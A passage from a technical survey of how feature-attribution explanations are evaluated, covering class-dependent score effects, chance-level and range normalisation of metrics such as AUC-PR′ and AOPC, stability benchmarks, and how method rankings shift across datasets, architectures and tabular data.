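In the last row, the adjusted score is negative even though both classes have positive scores. If better attributions raise the rarer class's score from 0.6 to 0.8, the mean rises by 0.02 but the penalty rises by 0.10, so the adjusted score falls to −0.18. Averaging within each class and then across classes removes the dependence on the class mix.

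The class mix didn't affect the penalty in the original experiments, because every class contributed 300 series. But with two equally large classes and α = 1, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. On FordB with InceptionTime and the local average, it is 0.013 or 0.014 for Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and occlusion. That is the score of the class that barely responds to removal, so the adjustment discards most of the information the metric could provide about these methods.

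With many classes, the penalty can be too small to reveal a failure in one of them. If six classes score 0.5 and a seventh scores 0, the mean is 0.43 and the adjusted score is still 0.36. Baer and colleagues note that averaging over pairs may understate the differences on ElectricDevices. They also recommend reporting results separately for each class, which avoids these problems.

### How the size of the evidence sets the chance level

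Classes can also differ in how much of the input carries the evidence, which changes the score a random attribution gets. When experimenters know which features are informative, they can measure precision, the share of top-ranked features that are informative. The expected precision of a random attribution equals the share of all input features that are informative. A precision of 0.4 is therefore twice the chance level if the evidence fills 20% of a series, but only at the chance level if the evidence fills 40%.

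Precision also depends on how far down the ranking one looks. A common remedy is to average it over all levels of recall, which is the share of the informative features found so far. This gives the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC-PR. A correction for the informative share π then gives

AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − π) / (1 − π).

Subtracting π, the evidence's share of the input, from the AUC-PR and dividing by 1 − π corrects for the size of the evidence. A perfect ranking then gets 1 and a random one gets about 0. An AUC-PR of 0.5 becomes 0.375 when π is 0.2 and 0.167 when π is 0.4. The same correction works for relevance mass accuracy, where a random positive map has an expected score equal to the evidence region's share of the input.

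For short inputs, the chance level can be well above π. One common way to compute the area is to average the precision at the rank of each informative feature. With two informative features out of five, a random ranking then scores 0.59 on average instead of 0.40. With 30 out of 150, it scores 0.22 instead of 0.20. Scoring a few hundred random maps gives the chance level directly, however the area is computed.

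The degradation score needs no such correction because the expected score of a random ranking is always zero. However, the score's upper limit still depends on the size of the evidence.

### Classes that differ only in a planted signal

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) investigated when class differences arise by generating series in which they knew where the signal was. Each series had 150 steps of Gaussian noise plus one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend) at a random position.

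The researchers made two datasets with each pattern, eight in all. In the amplitude datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps in both classes but was twice as strong in class 1. In the length datasets, it was equally strong in both classes but lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series per dataset and scored Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion on another 300. For the degradation score, they replaced a number of steps equal to the pattern's length with zeros or noise.

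AUC-PR′, which measures whether an attribution finds the planted pattern, was higher for class 1 on seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for class 0 on six. On five datasets, the two metrics were higher for opposite classes. Even within each class, they were only weakly correlated across series, with rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29.

Baer and colleagues pooled the two networks when comparing classes, but much of the conflict comes from ResNet. The averages below are for the sine wave that differs in strength.

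| Network | AUC-PR′, class 0 | AUC-PR′, class 1 | Degradation, class 0 | Degradation, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| InceptionTime | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

With InceptionTime, both metrics favour class 1 on this dataset, on the trend that differs in strength and on the sine wave that differs in length, so the conflict disappears on three of the five datasets. The data can't be the only cause of the conflict, because both networks learned from the same series.

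The ResNet result also fits poorly with a simple version of the proposed cause. Removing the pattern should make a series look more like class 0, which has the weaker signal, so predictions of class 0 should be hard to disturb. On ResNet, however, they were easier to disturb than predictions of class 1. Running the network on noise with no pattern would show whether it defaults to class 1 instead.

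The researchers conclude that degradation scores may not reveal whether an attribution finds the features that distinguish the classes. This is a fair warning, but the experiment can't show which of the two metrics is wrong about the model. As the researchers acknowledge, AUC-PR′ assumes that a good attribution covers the whole pattern, but a network may use only part of it, such as the steps where a level shift begins and ends. For a 60-step pattern, an attribution that ranked four such steps first and the rest at random would get an AUC-PR′ of only about 0.14, however faithful it was to the model.

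In the length datasets, a 30-step pattern differs from a 60-step one partly because the signal is absent from the other 30 steps. The evidence for class 0 may therefore lie outside the planted pattern, where AUC-PR′ counts it as an error. The degradation score also covers 30 removals for class 0 and 60 for class 1, so the averages for the two classes come from different tests.

Accuracy was at least 90% in every case except InceptionTime on the pulse that differs in strength, where it was 72%. The attributions explained the predicted class, but the results are grouped by the true class, so over a quarter of the series in that case count toward a class that the network did not predict. Baer and colleagues caution that they tested only simple series with a single short pattern and did not test any attribution methods designed for time series.

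### How confidence limits a score

When a metric uses probabilities, the model's confidence in the original prediction limits the score. A probability can't fall below zero, so if the model assigned a probability of 0.55 to the intact input, AOPC can't exceed 0.55. A probability of 0.99 can fall much further, but it can rise by at most 0.01.

The second limit helps explain why Input times Gradient and DeepSHAP did worse than random removal in LeRF order on CIFAR-10. Tomsett and colleagues' network classified 59% of the test images with a confidence above 0.99. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods did better than random removal. The result of a LeRF comparison can therefore change with the share of confident predictions.

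In the same experiment, attributions for frog images generally had better MoRF scores, worse LeRF scores and better single-feature correlations than those for other classes. Both AOPC results mean that the network's confidence in frogs fell more than usual, whether the researchers started with the most or the least relevant features. The single-feature correlations suggest that the frog attributions may also have been more faithful, but neither AOPC score alone can establish this. Tomsett and colleagues did not identify the cause.

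### Normalising by the attainable range

Besides model confidence, the highest and lowest attainable AOPC scores depend on how many features a model uses and how it combines them, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC*. They average the drops in model output over the removal steps, excluding the unaltered input. Their examples are four small models that each output 1 at (1, 1, 1, 1), and removed features are replaced with zero. OR outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and AND outputs 1 only if both are.

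| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible ranking for the OR model. The AND model loses output as soon as either feature of a pair is missing, while the OR model keeps its output until both are missing.

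Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for the same model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the first linear model, the correct ranking has an AOPC of 0.75 and a normalised score of 1. For the second, the incorrect ranking x₄, x₃, x₁, x₂ also has an AOPC of 0.75, but its normalised score is 0.73.

The ranges vary as much on trained language models. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, the upper limit of AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. An AOPC of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared AOPC across models without correcting for these differences in range.

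They obtained the exact limits by trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for short texts. A faster exact method uses the fact that the model's output depends only on which features are missing. It runs the model once for each of the 2^N possible sets of missing features, then finds the best and worst orders with a standard dynamic programme. For 12 features, this takes 4,096 model runs, compared with 479 million orders.

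For longer texts, the researchers use beam search, which builds an order one feature at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² model runs for a text of N features. With B = 5, a text of 100 features took around a minute on an A100 GPU, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. B = 5 was enough on four of the five datasets, but the models trained on AG-News, a set of news articles, needed B = 1,000. Beam search can miss the true limits, so an attribution may score above 1 or below 0. The researchers recommend doubling B until the limits stop changing, which makes this less likely.

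One study scored eight attribution methods on 12 language models and used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. For models ranked by AOPC in MoRF order, τ was 0.93 on film reviews but only 0.25 on AG-News. In LeRF order, it ranged from 0.43 to 1.0. The rankings of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99.

Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing attribution methods on one model, though they say they may not have tested enough models and datasets to be sure. This is always true for a single input, since rescaling can't change how the methods rank. But rescaling can change how they rank when scores are averaged over several inputs, as in this invented example.

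| | Limits | Method A, AOPC | Method B, AOPC | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Mean | | **0.35** | 0.33 | 0.31 | **0.72** |

The raw average gives most weight to inputs with a wide range, while the normalised average weights every input equally. Neither choice is always right. If an input's range is very small, a trivial difference in output can move its normalised score from 0 to 1, and if the range is zero, the score is undefined. Evaluators should therefore report how many inputs have a negligible range.

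Normalisation also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The search looks for the order that lowers the output most, and part of that drop may come from the model's response to partly masked text. If so, the upper limit is higher than any faithful ranking should reach.

Computing the limits separately for each class would help explain the gaps in the time-series experiments. If even the best order of removal hardly lowers the probability of a class, the low scores come from the model and the replacement. If a good order exists but the attributions don't find it, the low scores come from the attributions. For a series of 500 steps in 50 blocks, a beam search with B = 5 would take about 12,500 model runs.

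### Comparing explanations only when the prediction stays the same

Stability metrics have a related problem, because altering an input can change the predicted class, and the attribution may then need to change too. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore compare the attributions of an image and its altered copy only if the model predicts the same class for both. They call the share of images that pass this test the retention rate.

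The benchmark covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MS COCO, a set of everyday scenes with several objects. It tests four networks and four attribution methods under five alterations: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. The stability score averages three measures of agreement between the two heatmaps: structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns; a rank correlation ρ, rescaled as (ρ + 1)/2; and the overlap of the 100 highest values.

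The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives these results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| | Rotation | Noise | Shift | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Images retained | 58.8% | 70.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

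Grad-CAM was the most stable method on all three datasets, with average scores of 0.72 on ImageNet, 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 on COCO. Integrated Gradients came second with 0.46, 0.54 and 0.44, and LIME came last.

The last three columns of the table appear to use very few images. Their retention rates of under 0.1% leave fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet images, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every condition kept at least 553 pairs. These rates are also surprisingly low, since networks trained on ImageNet usually tolerate small shifts and moderate compression, and most predictions here did not change when noise was added. An error in the processing seems possible. The paper's average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet matches the average for rotation and noise alone, whereas the average over all five alterations would be about 25%.

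Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Grad-CAM's average of 0.72 on ImageNet is below 0.79, the lowest score the paper reports for any of the four networks. The main text reports the lowest stability on COCO, while the supplement reports it on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the four methods seems more reliable than the exact scores or the comparison between datasets.

For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new one for 80 classes and chose not to fine-tune the networks. If the new layer was untrained, its predictions mean little, and the retention rate may be high only because the layer assigns most images to the same few classes. ResNet-50 retained 88% of the COCO images after rotation, compared with 59% on ImageNet.

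The stability score can also mislead because two unrelated rankings, which have a correlation of 0, score 0.5 after rescaling. Integrated Gradients' score of 0.60 on ImageNet therefore corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.21, and LIME's 0.58 to about 0.16. The paper describes the order of importance as largely preserved for these methods, but such low correlations don't support that description. Grad-CAM's score of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of 0.93, which is high enough to support it.

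The formulas compare heatmaps pixel by pixel without first realigning them, so when an image is rotated or shifted, an attribution that correctly follows the object to its new position loses points. Coarse heatmaps like Grad-CAM's lose fewer points because their neighbouring pixels have similar values. This may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead and part of the finding that rotation destabilises attributions more than noise does. Reversing the rotation on the second heatmap before the comparison would remove the effect.

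Filtering by prediction is still sensible, but it changes which images are tested. Images near a decision boundary drop out first, so the remaining ones tend to be those the model classifies confidently. A fragile network may keep only its easiest images and appear as stable as a robust one that keeps nearly all of them. Two attribution methods applied to the same network are tested on the same retained images, so their comparison is fair. To compare networks, an evaluator can use only the images that pass the filter on every network and report how many remain. The filter also ignores changes in confidence, so a prediction whose confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.51 passes, although the evidence behind it may have changed a great deal. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a stricter test, but they did not try it.

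## Comparing results across image datasets

Scores can differ between datasets for more reasons than they can between classes, because the network and image size often change too. In their benchmark of eight image datasets, Gevaert and colleagues scored the attributions for 256 correctly classified images per dataset.

| Image size | Datasets | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | Two convolutional layers, one hidden layer | At least 90% |
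| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (objects), SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-20 | At least 90%; CIFAR-100: 90.6% top-five |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18 | 89.1%, 91.6% and 83.7% top-five |

Top-five accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The metrics used raw class scores, and the dataset mean replaced removed features unless stated otherwise. The journal version of the paper (2024) reports 14 attribution methods, but its table of methods lists 17.

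### Which methods beat random numbers

Any useful attribution method should beat a reference method that gives every pixel a random number. Gevaert and colleagues checked this with a paired t-test for each method and metric, requiring p < 0.01 after correcting for the number of methods. This test is easy to pass. With 256 images, a method passes if its average lead is about 0.2 standard deviations of the differences, and it may then beat the random reference on only 58% of the images.

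On MNIST, most methods beat the random reference on nearly all metrics. FashionMNIST has the same image size and was tested with the same type of network, but there Grad-CAM and its variants, guided backpropagation, Deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did significantly worse than the other methods. Testing only on MNIST would not have revealed this.

On SVHN, several methods beat the reference on every metric. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results depended more on the metric. Methods with coarse heatmaps (Grad-CAM and its variants, LIME, KernelSHAP, and XRAI, which scores whole regions) led on some metrics, while methods that assign values pixel by pixel (DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT, and Expected Gradients, also called GradientSHAP) led on others. The same split appeared on all three datasets of large photographs, which had similar results.

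Part of the split may come from the metrics. For example, coarse heatmaps tended to do better on Impact Coverage. This metric adds an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the prediction, to the image. It then takes as many top-ranked pixels as the patch contains and divides the number that fall inside the patch by the number of pixels in either set. Suppose the patch covers 2,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, but only 250 of them change the prediction. An attribution that ranks those 250 first and all other pixels at random scores about 0.08, while one that marks the whole patch scores 1. Gevaert and colleagues suggest this explanation for the coarse heatmaps' better scores but did not test it.

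A basic sanity check, replacing the network's weights with random numbers, gave different results on different datasets. Gevaert and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the attributions before and after this replacement. They counted an absolute correlation above 0.2 as a failure, because it means the attributions depend too little on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation failed on every dataset, while Gradient and Integrated Gradients passed on all of them. XRAI passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its developers had run the check, but failed on others.

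### Consistency and agreement by dataset

Most metrics had their highest Krippendorff's alpha on MNIST and FashionMNIST, so they ranked the attribution methods most consistently on the simplest images. But alpha showed no clear pattern between the 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 datasets. Insertion had a low alpha on almost every dataset. Only max-sensitivity, which measures stability, and Impact Coverage, which requires large images, were generally more consistent than the other metrics. However, Impact Coverage uses adversarial patches, which have strong contrast, so a method that merely highlights contrast would reliably score well on it.

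Alpha may be high on small images partly because some methods consistently rank at the bottom, as several may have done on FashionMNIST. Such methods raise alpha, just as the edge detector did on CIFAR-10. Recomputing alpha without these methods would test this explanation.

The correlations between metrics were mostly weak and formed a similar pattern at all three image sizes, but deletion and IROF, which removes whole segments, agreed more on small images. This makes sense because dividing a 28 × 28 image into 100 segments leaves about 8 pixels in each, compared with about 500 in a 224 × 224 image.

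Gevaert and colleagues found strong negative correlations between scores in MoRF and LeRF order, so they called the pairs largely redundant and suggested computing only one score from each pair. Because a low MoRF score and a high LeRF score are both good, a negative correlation means the two orders favour the same images, provided the researchers did not reverse either scale first. Tomsett and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, so it seems unwise to drop one order without checking the correlation on one's own data.

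### A comparison that reverses

DeepSHAP requires more computation than DeepLIFT because it averages over several references. To find out whether the extra computation is worthwhile, Gevaert and colleagues calculated the share of images on which DeepSHAP scored better, a measure called the common language effect size (CLES).

On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of images (the CLES) for most metrics. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, DeepLIFT scored better on most images for almost all metrics. With 256 images, the 95% margin of error around 60% is about 6 percentage points, so the ImageNet result is unlikely to be due to chance. But choosing DeepSHAP for ImageNet would still give the lower-scoring attribution on 20% to 40% of images.

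The experiment doesn't show why the order reverses, though the replacement value may have influenced this. The software library that Gevaert and colleagues used gives DeepLIFT an all-zero reference by default. On normalised data, zero is the dataset mean, the same value that replaced the removed pixels. If they kept the default, this match could have favoured DeepLIFT, but it would have applied to all three datasets, so it can't explain the reversal by itself.

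### How image size adds noise

Sensitivity-n removes random subsets of pixels, and subsets of the same size cover a much smaller share of a larger image. One pixel is 0.13% of an MNIST image, 64 times its share of a 224 × 224 image. If each subset contains ten pixels, 100 subsets include about 72% of the pixels in an MNIST image but only about 2% of those in the larger image, so most of the larger heatmap has no effect on the score.

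Gevaert and colleagues devised their segment variant, Seg-Sensitivity-n, for this reason:

SegSensₙ = r( Σₗ∈L ēₗ , f(x) − f(x without L) ),

where L is a set of n segments, ēₗ is the mean attribution in segment l, and r is the Pearson correlation over 100 such sets. If an image has 100 segments and each set contains ten, nearly every segment appears in the test, on average about ten times.

They also used their 100 scores for each image to compute the signal-to-noise ratio μ²/σ², where μ is the mean of an image's scores and σ is their standard deviation. Segments gave a higher ratio on every dataset, with the largest gains on the three datasets of large photographs. For example, if the true correlation for an image is 0.05, drawing 100 random subsets adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the ratio is 0.25. If removing segments raises the true correlation to 0.4, the standard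 deviation of the error is about 0.08 and the ratio is about 23.

The ratio rises with the size of the scores, whether or not the scores differ between methods. A metric that gave every method a steady 0.9 would have a high ratio but wouldn't help in choosing between methods. The segment version's higher alpha on large photographs is therefore better evidence than the ratio that this version helps.

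Averaging attributions within each segment can also penalise a correct attribution when segments differ in size. For example, the linear model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + 0x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1) could be split into three segments, with x₂ and x₃ together and x₁ and x₄ each alone. The correct attribution has segment means of 4, 1.5 and 0, while removing each segment lowers the score by 4, 3 and 0. The correlation between the means and the score drops is 0.91, but it would be 1 if the metric used sums. The printed formula averages absolute values, although the text describes a plain average, so users with signed attributions should check which one their software computes.

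### The same architectures on several datasets

Gevaert and colleagues changed the network whenever they changed the image size, but Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, ran the same architectures on different datasets. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional architectures and four datasets: ImageNet, Places-365, Food-101 (dishes) and NWPU-RESISC45 (satellite and aerial images). They used 13 of the 24 possible dataset-architecture pairs, each in MoRF and LeRF order, for a total of 26 test cases. The score is the area under the network's accuracy curve as pixels are removed.

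Duan and colleagues compared the rankings of the eight attribution methods across every combination of three models (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) and three datasets (ImageNet, Food-101 and NWPU-RESISC45). They called a Spearman correlation above 0.8 between rankings strong.

| What changes | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Architecture, with the same dataset and removal order | 2 of 18 |
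| Dataset, with the same architecture and removal order | 5 of 18 |
| Removal order, with the same dataset and architecture | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with VGG-19 but came third from last on Food-101 with the same network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with the other two architectures.

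The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. The correlation is 1 − Σd²/84, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. If only the first and fourth methods swap places, Σd² is 18 and the correlation falls to 0.79, below the threshold. This can happen even when the two methods have almost equal scores. The counts therefore show that rankings often change, but they don't measure how often a method does clearly better than the others on one dataset and clearly worse on another.

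The last row of the table also limits what we can conclude from the strong correlations Gevaert and colleagues found between MoRF and LeRF scores. These correlations, like the ones they found between replacement values, compare images rather than the ranking of the methods.

The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. With ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45, the ranking after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) was almost the same as after 100 and 150, and only slightly different from after 50. But checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and most of their training, so this stability doesn't show that two separately trained networks would give similar rankings.

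Duan and colleagues also tested ROAD, which fills in removed pixels using their neighbours. They used ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each with both removal orders, which gave four rankings. No two of these rankings correlated strongly, and they concluded that ROAD did no better than simple removal.

This is weak evidence against ROAD. The correlation of 0.58 that its developers reported between the two orders on CIFAR-10 was not strong either. The comparison across datasets also changed the architecture, and if the methods' relative quality depends on the network, an accurate metric should rank them differently.

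### A leaderboard over 26 test cases

Meta-Rank combines the 26 rankings into one leaderboard. For each pair of methods, it converts the share P of test cases in which the first beats the second into log(P/(1 − P)), then fits scores whose differences match these values. Input times Gradient came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution came last with −3.97.

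If the logarithm is natural, the gap of 0.25 between the top two methods means that Input times Gradient should beat the runner-up in about 56% of cases, or 14 or 15 of the 26. That margin is too small to show which method is better. The test cases also overlap, and ten of them use NWPU-RESISC45, so satellite and aerial images affect the result more than any other type.

Duan and colleagues suggest that Input times Gradient leads because multiplying by the input makes its attributions more stable. The value used to replace removed pixels could also explain its lead. The top three methods all measure a feature's contribution relative to a reference, which is often zero. If the benchmark also replaced removed pixels with zeros, it favoured these methods for the reason Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. Rerunning the benchmark with noise or a blur instead of zeros would show how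 much of their lead depends on the replacement matching the reference.

### Evidence that rankings can carry over

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. LATEC covers flat images, three-dimensional medical volumes, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. For each type of data, it uses three datasets and three model architectures, one of which is a transformer. The image datasets are ImageNet, a set of retinal scans, and RESISC45, a set of satellite and aerial images that Meta-Rank also uses.

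Klein and colleagues found only minimal differences between the rankings on different datasets of the same data type. The main exceptions were that the rankings of Grad-CAM and its variants varied more between network architectures, and that LRP behaved differently on transformers, where it needed different rules.

Rankings changed between types of data. When I averaged each method's ranks over the benchmark's 11 faithfulness metrics, LIME came last of 17 methods on images (average rank 14.7) but first of 14 on point clouds (5.2). Klein and colleagues attribute its poor results on images and volumes to the many dimensions of such data and the difficulty of choosing suitable regions to mask. Expected Gradients, their overall recommendation, had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 on point clouds, slightly worse than the midpoint of 7.5, so users with point clouds have little reason to choose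 it for faithfulness.

Differences in study design explain some of the apparent contradiction between LATEC and Meta-Rank. Meta-Rank uses one metric in two removal orders and a strict threshold for agreement. LATEC uses many metrics and takes the median score over many samples, which smooths out ranking reversals that a single metric would show. LATEC also includes attribution methods that do badly on every image dataset, which makes the rankings more alike across datasets but doesn't help readers choose among the best methods.

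The metrics also disagreed about as much on one dataset as on another. Their ranks for Occlusion, Input times Gradient, ScoreCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT were significantly closer together than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. Switching to a different dataset is therefore unlikely to resolve a conflict between metrics.

Some metrics may not work as intended on larger images. Grad-CAM's heatmaps scored as complex on LATEC's three complexity metrics, although Klein and colleagues thought they looked more localised and less noisy than others. The metrics treat every pixel separately, so a few isolated pixels score better than one compact region. Klein and colleagues suspect that this approach works better on small images such as those in MNIST, on which researchers first presented the metrics.

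### Separating the dataset from everything else

Most of these comparisons change several things together.

| Comparison | Held constant | Changes along with the images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST and ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues | Metrics, replacement rule | Architecture, image size, colour, number of classes, accuracy |
| MNIST and FashionMNIST, Gevaert and colleagues | Architecture, image size, number of classes | Weights, possibly accuracy |
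| Food-101 and ImageNet, Duan and colleagues | Architecture, removal rule | Weights, training procedure, number of classes, accuracy |
| ImageNet and RESISC45, Klein and colleagues | Architecture | Weights, training procedure, number of classes, accuracy, some settings of methods and metrics |

The best-controlled comparison is between MNIST and FashionMNIST, where several methods did much worse on one dataset than on the other. The comparison between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is similar, since both datasets have ten classes of 32 × 32 images and the experiments on both used a ResNet-20. These results are much stronger evidence that the dataset itself has an effect than the reversal between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, where the architecture and image size also changed.

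The ranking of attribution methods can change with the network's architecture, even when the images stay the same. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, evaluated 13 methods on eight networks, including a conventional convolutional network and several kinds of transformer, with the same data and preprocessing. Rankings from the convolutional network did not reliably carry over to the transformers. For example, Grad-CAM and its variants located objects best on the convolutional network and most transformers but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which combines image patches using less computation than standard attention.

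The results also depended on the metric. Nishankar and colleagues first scored location against boxes drawn around the objects, and Grad-CAM and its variants led. Scoring against exact outlines showed that this lead came largely from saturation, meaning that the box-based scores were too close to the maximum to show how accurate the heatmaps were. Faithfulness correlation hardly distinguished between the methods.

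An experiment to isolate the dataset's effect on a metric would vary one factor at a time. To separate image size from content, an evaluator could shrink ImageNet photographs to 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels and train the same architecture on each version. The evaluator could also train on only ten of the classes to measure the effect of the number of classes, and compare checkpoints with equal accuracy so that accuracy doesn't affect the results. The metric's settings, including the share of pixels removed and the rule for replacing them, should stay the same throughout.

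Each combination also needs several networks trained from different random starting weights, to show how much rankings vary when the dataset does not change. Suppose the rankings on CIFAR-10 and SVHN have a correlation of 0.6. If the rankings from two networks trained on CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.95, the dataset probably matters. If that correlation is 0.65, most of the difference would have appeared without changing the dataset. Klein and colleagues did not retrain their networks this way, and Duan and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same training run instead.

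Training one network on both datasets would also hold the weights constant. The weights were constant in Tomsett and colleagues' comparison of CIFAR-10 classes, which found differences between classes, because all the images went through the same network.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) shows how testing multiple models per dataset can help when comparing datasets, though it uses tables instead of images. A Rashomon set is a group of different models that fit the same data about equally well. For SHAP, a rank-based faithfulness score ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the models for California house prices and from 0.20 to 0.35 across those for wine quality. The ranges do not overlap, so the choice of model within each set can't explain the gap. However, the wine data consist of 11 correlated chemical measurements, and the lower scores could mean either that the attributions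 are worse or that the metric handles correlated features badly.

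## Tabular data, text, time series and graphs

Most metrics developed on images will still run on tables, text and graphs, but each data type needs its own rule for removing a feature. An image has thousands of pixels that share one colour scale, while a table may have eight columns in eight different units. The words of a sentence carry very unequal amounts of information. Graphs vary in size, and their nodes have no fixed order.

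| Data | Feature | Usual ways to remove it | Metrics that carry over | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | A column, or all the columns that encode one category | Mean, noise, value from another row | Deletion, single-feature correlation, Sensitivity-n | Correlated columns, location metrics |
| Text | A word or part of a word (token) | Cutting it out, a mask token, a zeroed embedding | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion | Grammar, comparisons across text lengths |
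| Time series | A time step or a segment | Zero, mean, reversed value, reordering | Degradation score | Removing single steps |
| Graphs | A node, an edge or a node's attributes | Deleting the edge, zeroing the attributes | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Implausible graphs |

### Columns in different units

Columns such as age in years and income in dollars have different scales, so evaluators rescale them before adding the same amount of noise to each. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) scaled every column to run from 0 to 1 and then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.1. Gaussian noise doesn't work for yes-or-no columns, so they flipped those values with probability σ√(2/π), or about 8%. The flips change a yes-or-no column by 0.08 on average, the same amount that the noise changes a continuous one.

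The rule equalises the average size of the changes but not how they are distributed. A continuous column changes slightly in almost every altered copy, while a yes-or-no column stays the same in 92% of the copies and changes by its full range in the rest. Scaling by the range is also sensitive to outliers. If one applicant earns $1 million and most earn under $100,000, noise of 0.1 shifts an income by about $100,000, which turns a typical applicant into a very unusual one.

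Categorical features cause a different problem. Most models need them encoded as one yes-or-no column per category, which expands the 20 columns of German Credit, one of the OpenXAI datasets, to 60. Setting the active housing column to zero leaves an applicant who doesn't own, rent or live rent-free, and setting a second column to one gives an applicant two kinds of housing. It is safer to treat all the columns for a categorical feature as a single feature, change them together to another valid category, and add up their attributions.

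### Two copies of the same column

Suppose a table records the same income in dollars (x₁) and euros (x₂), along with length of employment (x₃). After scaling, the two income columns are identical. A model that computes 3·max(x₁, x₂) + x₃ outputs 4 at (1, 1, 1).

| Removed (set to zero) | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 0 |
| x₂ | 4 | 0 |
| x₃ | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 3 |

Income supplies three quarters of the output, but removing either copy alone doesn't change it. Feature Ablation, which is occlusion applied to columns, therefore returns (0, 0, 1) and attributes none of the output to income. The Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5, 1). The single-feature correlation measures how well each method's attributions correlate with the drops in output when each feature is removed alone, which are (0, 0, 1). Feature Ablation therefore gets the best possible score, 1, and the Shapley values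 get the worst, −1.

Metrics that remove several columns together rank the two methods in the opposite order. The top two Shapley features are the two copies, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 3. Feature Ablation's top two are x₃ and one of the copies, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 1. The Shapley values also do better on deletion, with a mean output of 1.67 against 2.0 for Feature Ablation. On a table with strongly correlated columns, the single-feature correlation should not be the only faithfulness metric. An evaluator can cluster the columns by correlation and remove each cluster as a unit, as image metrics do with segments.

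### OpenXAI

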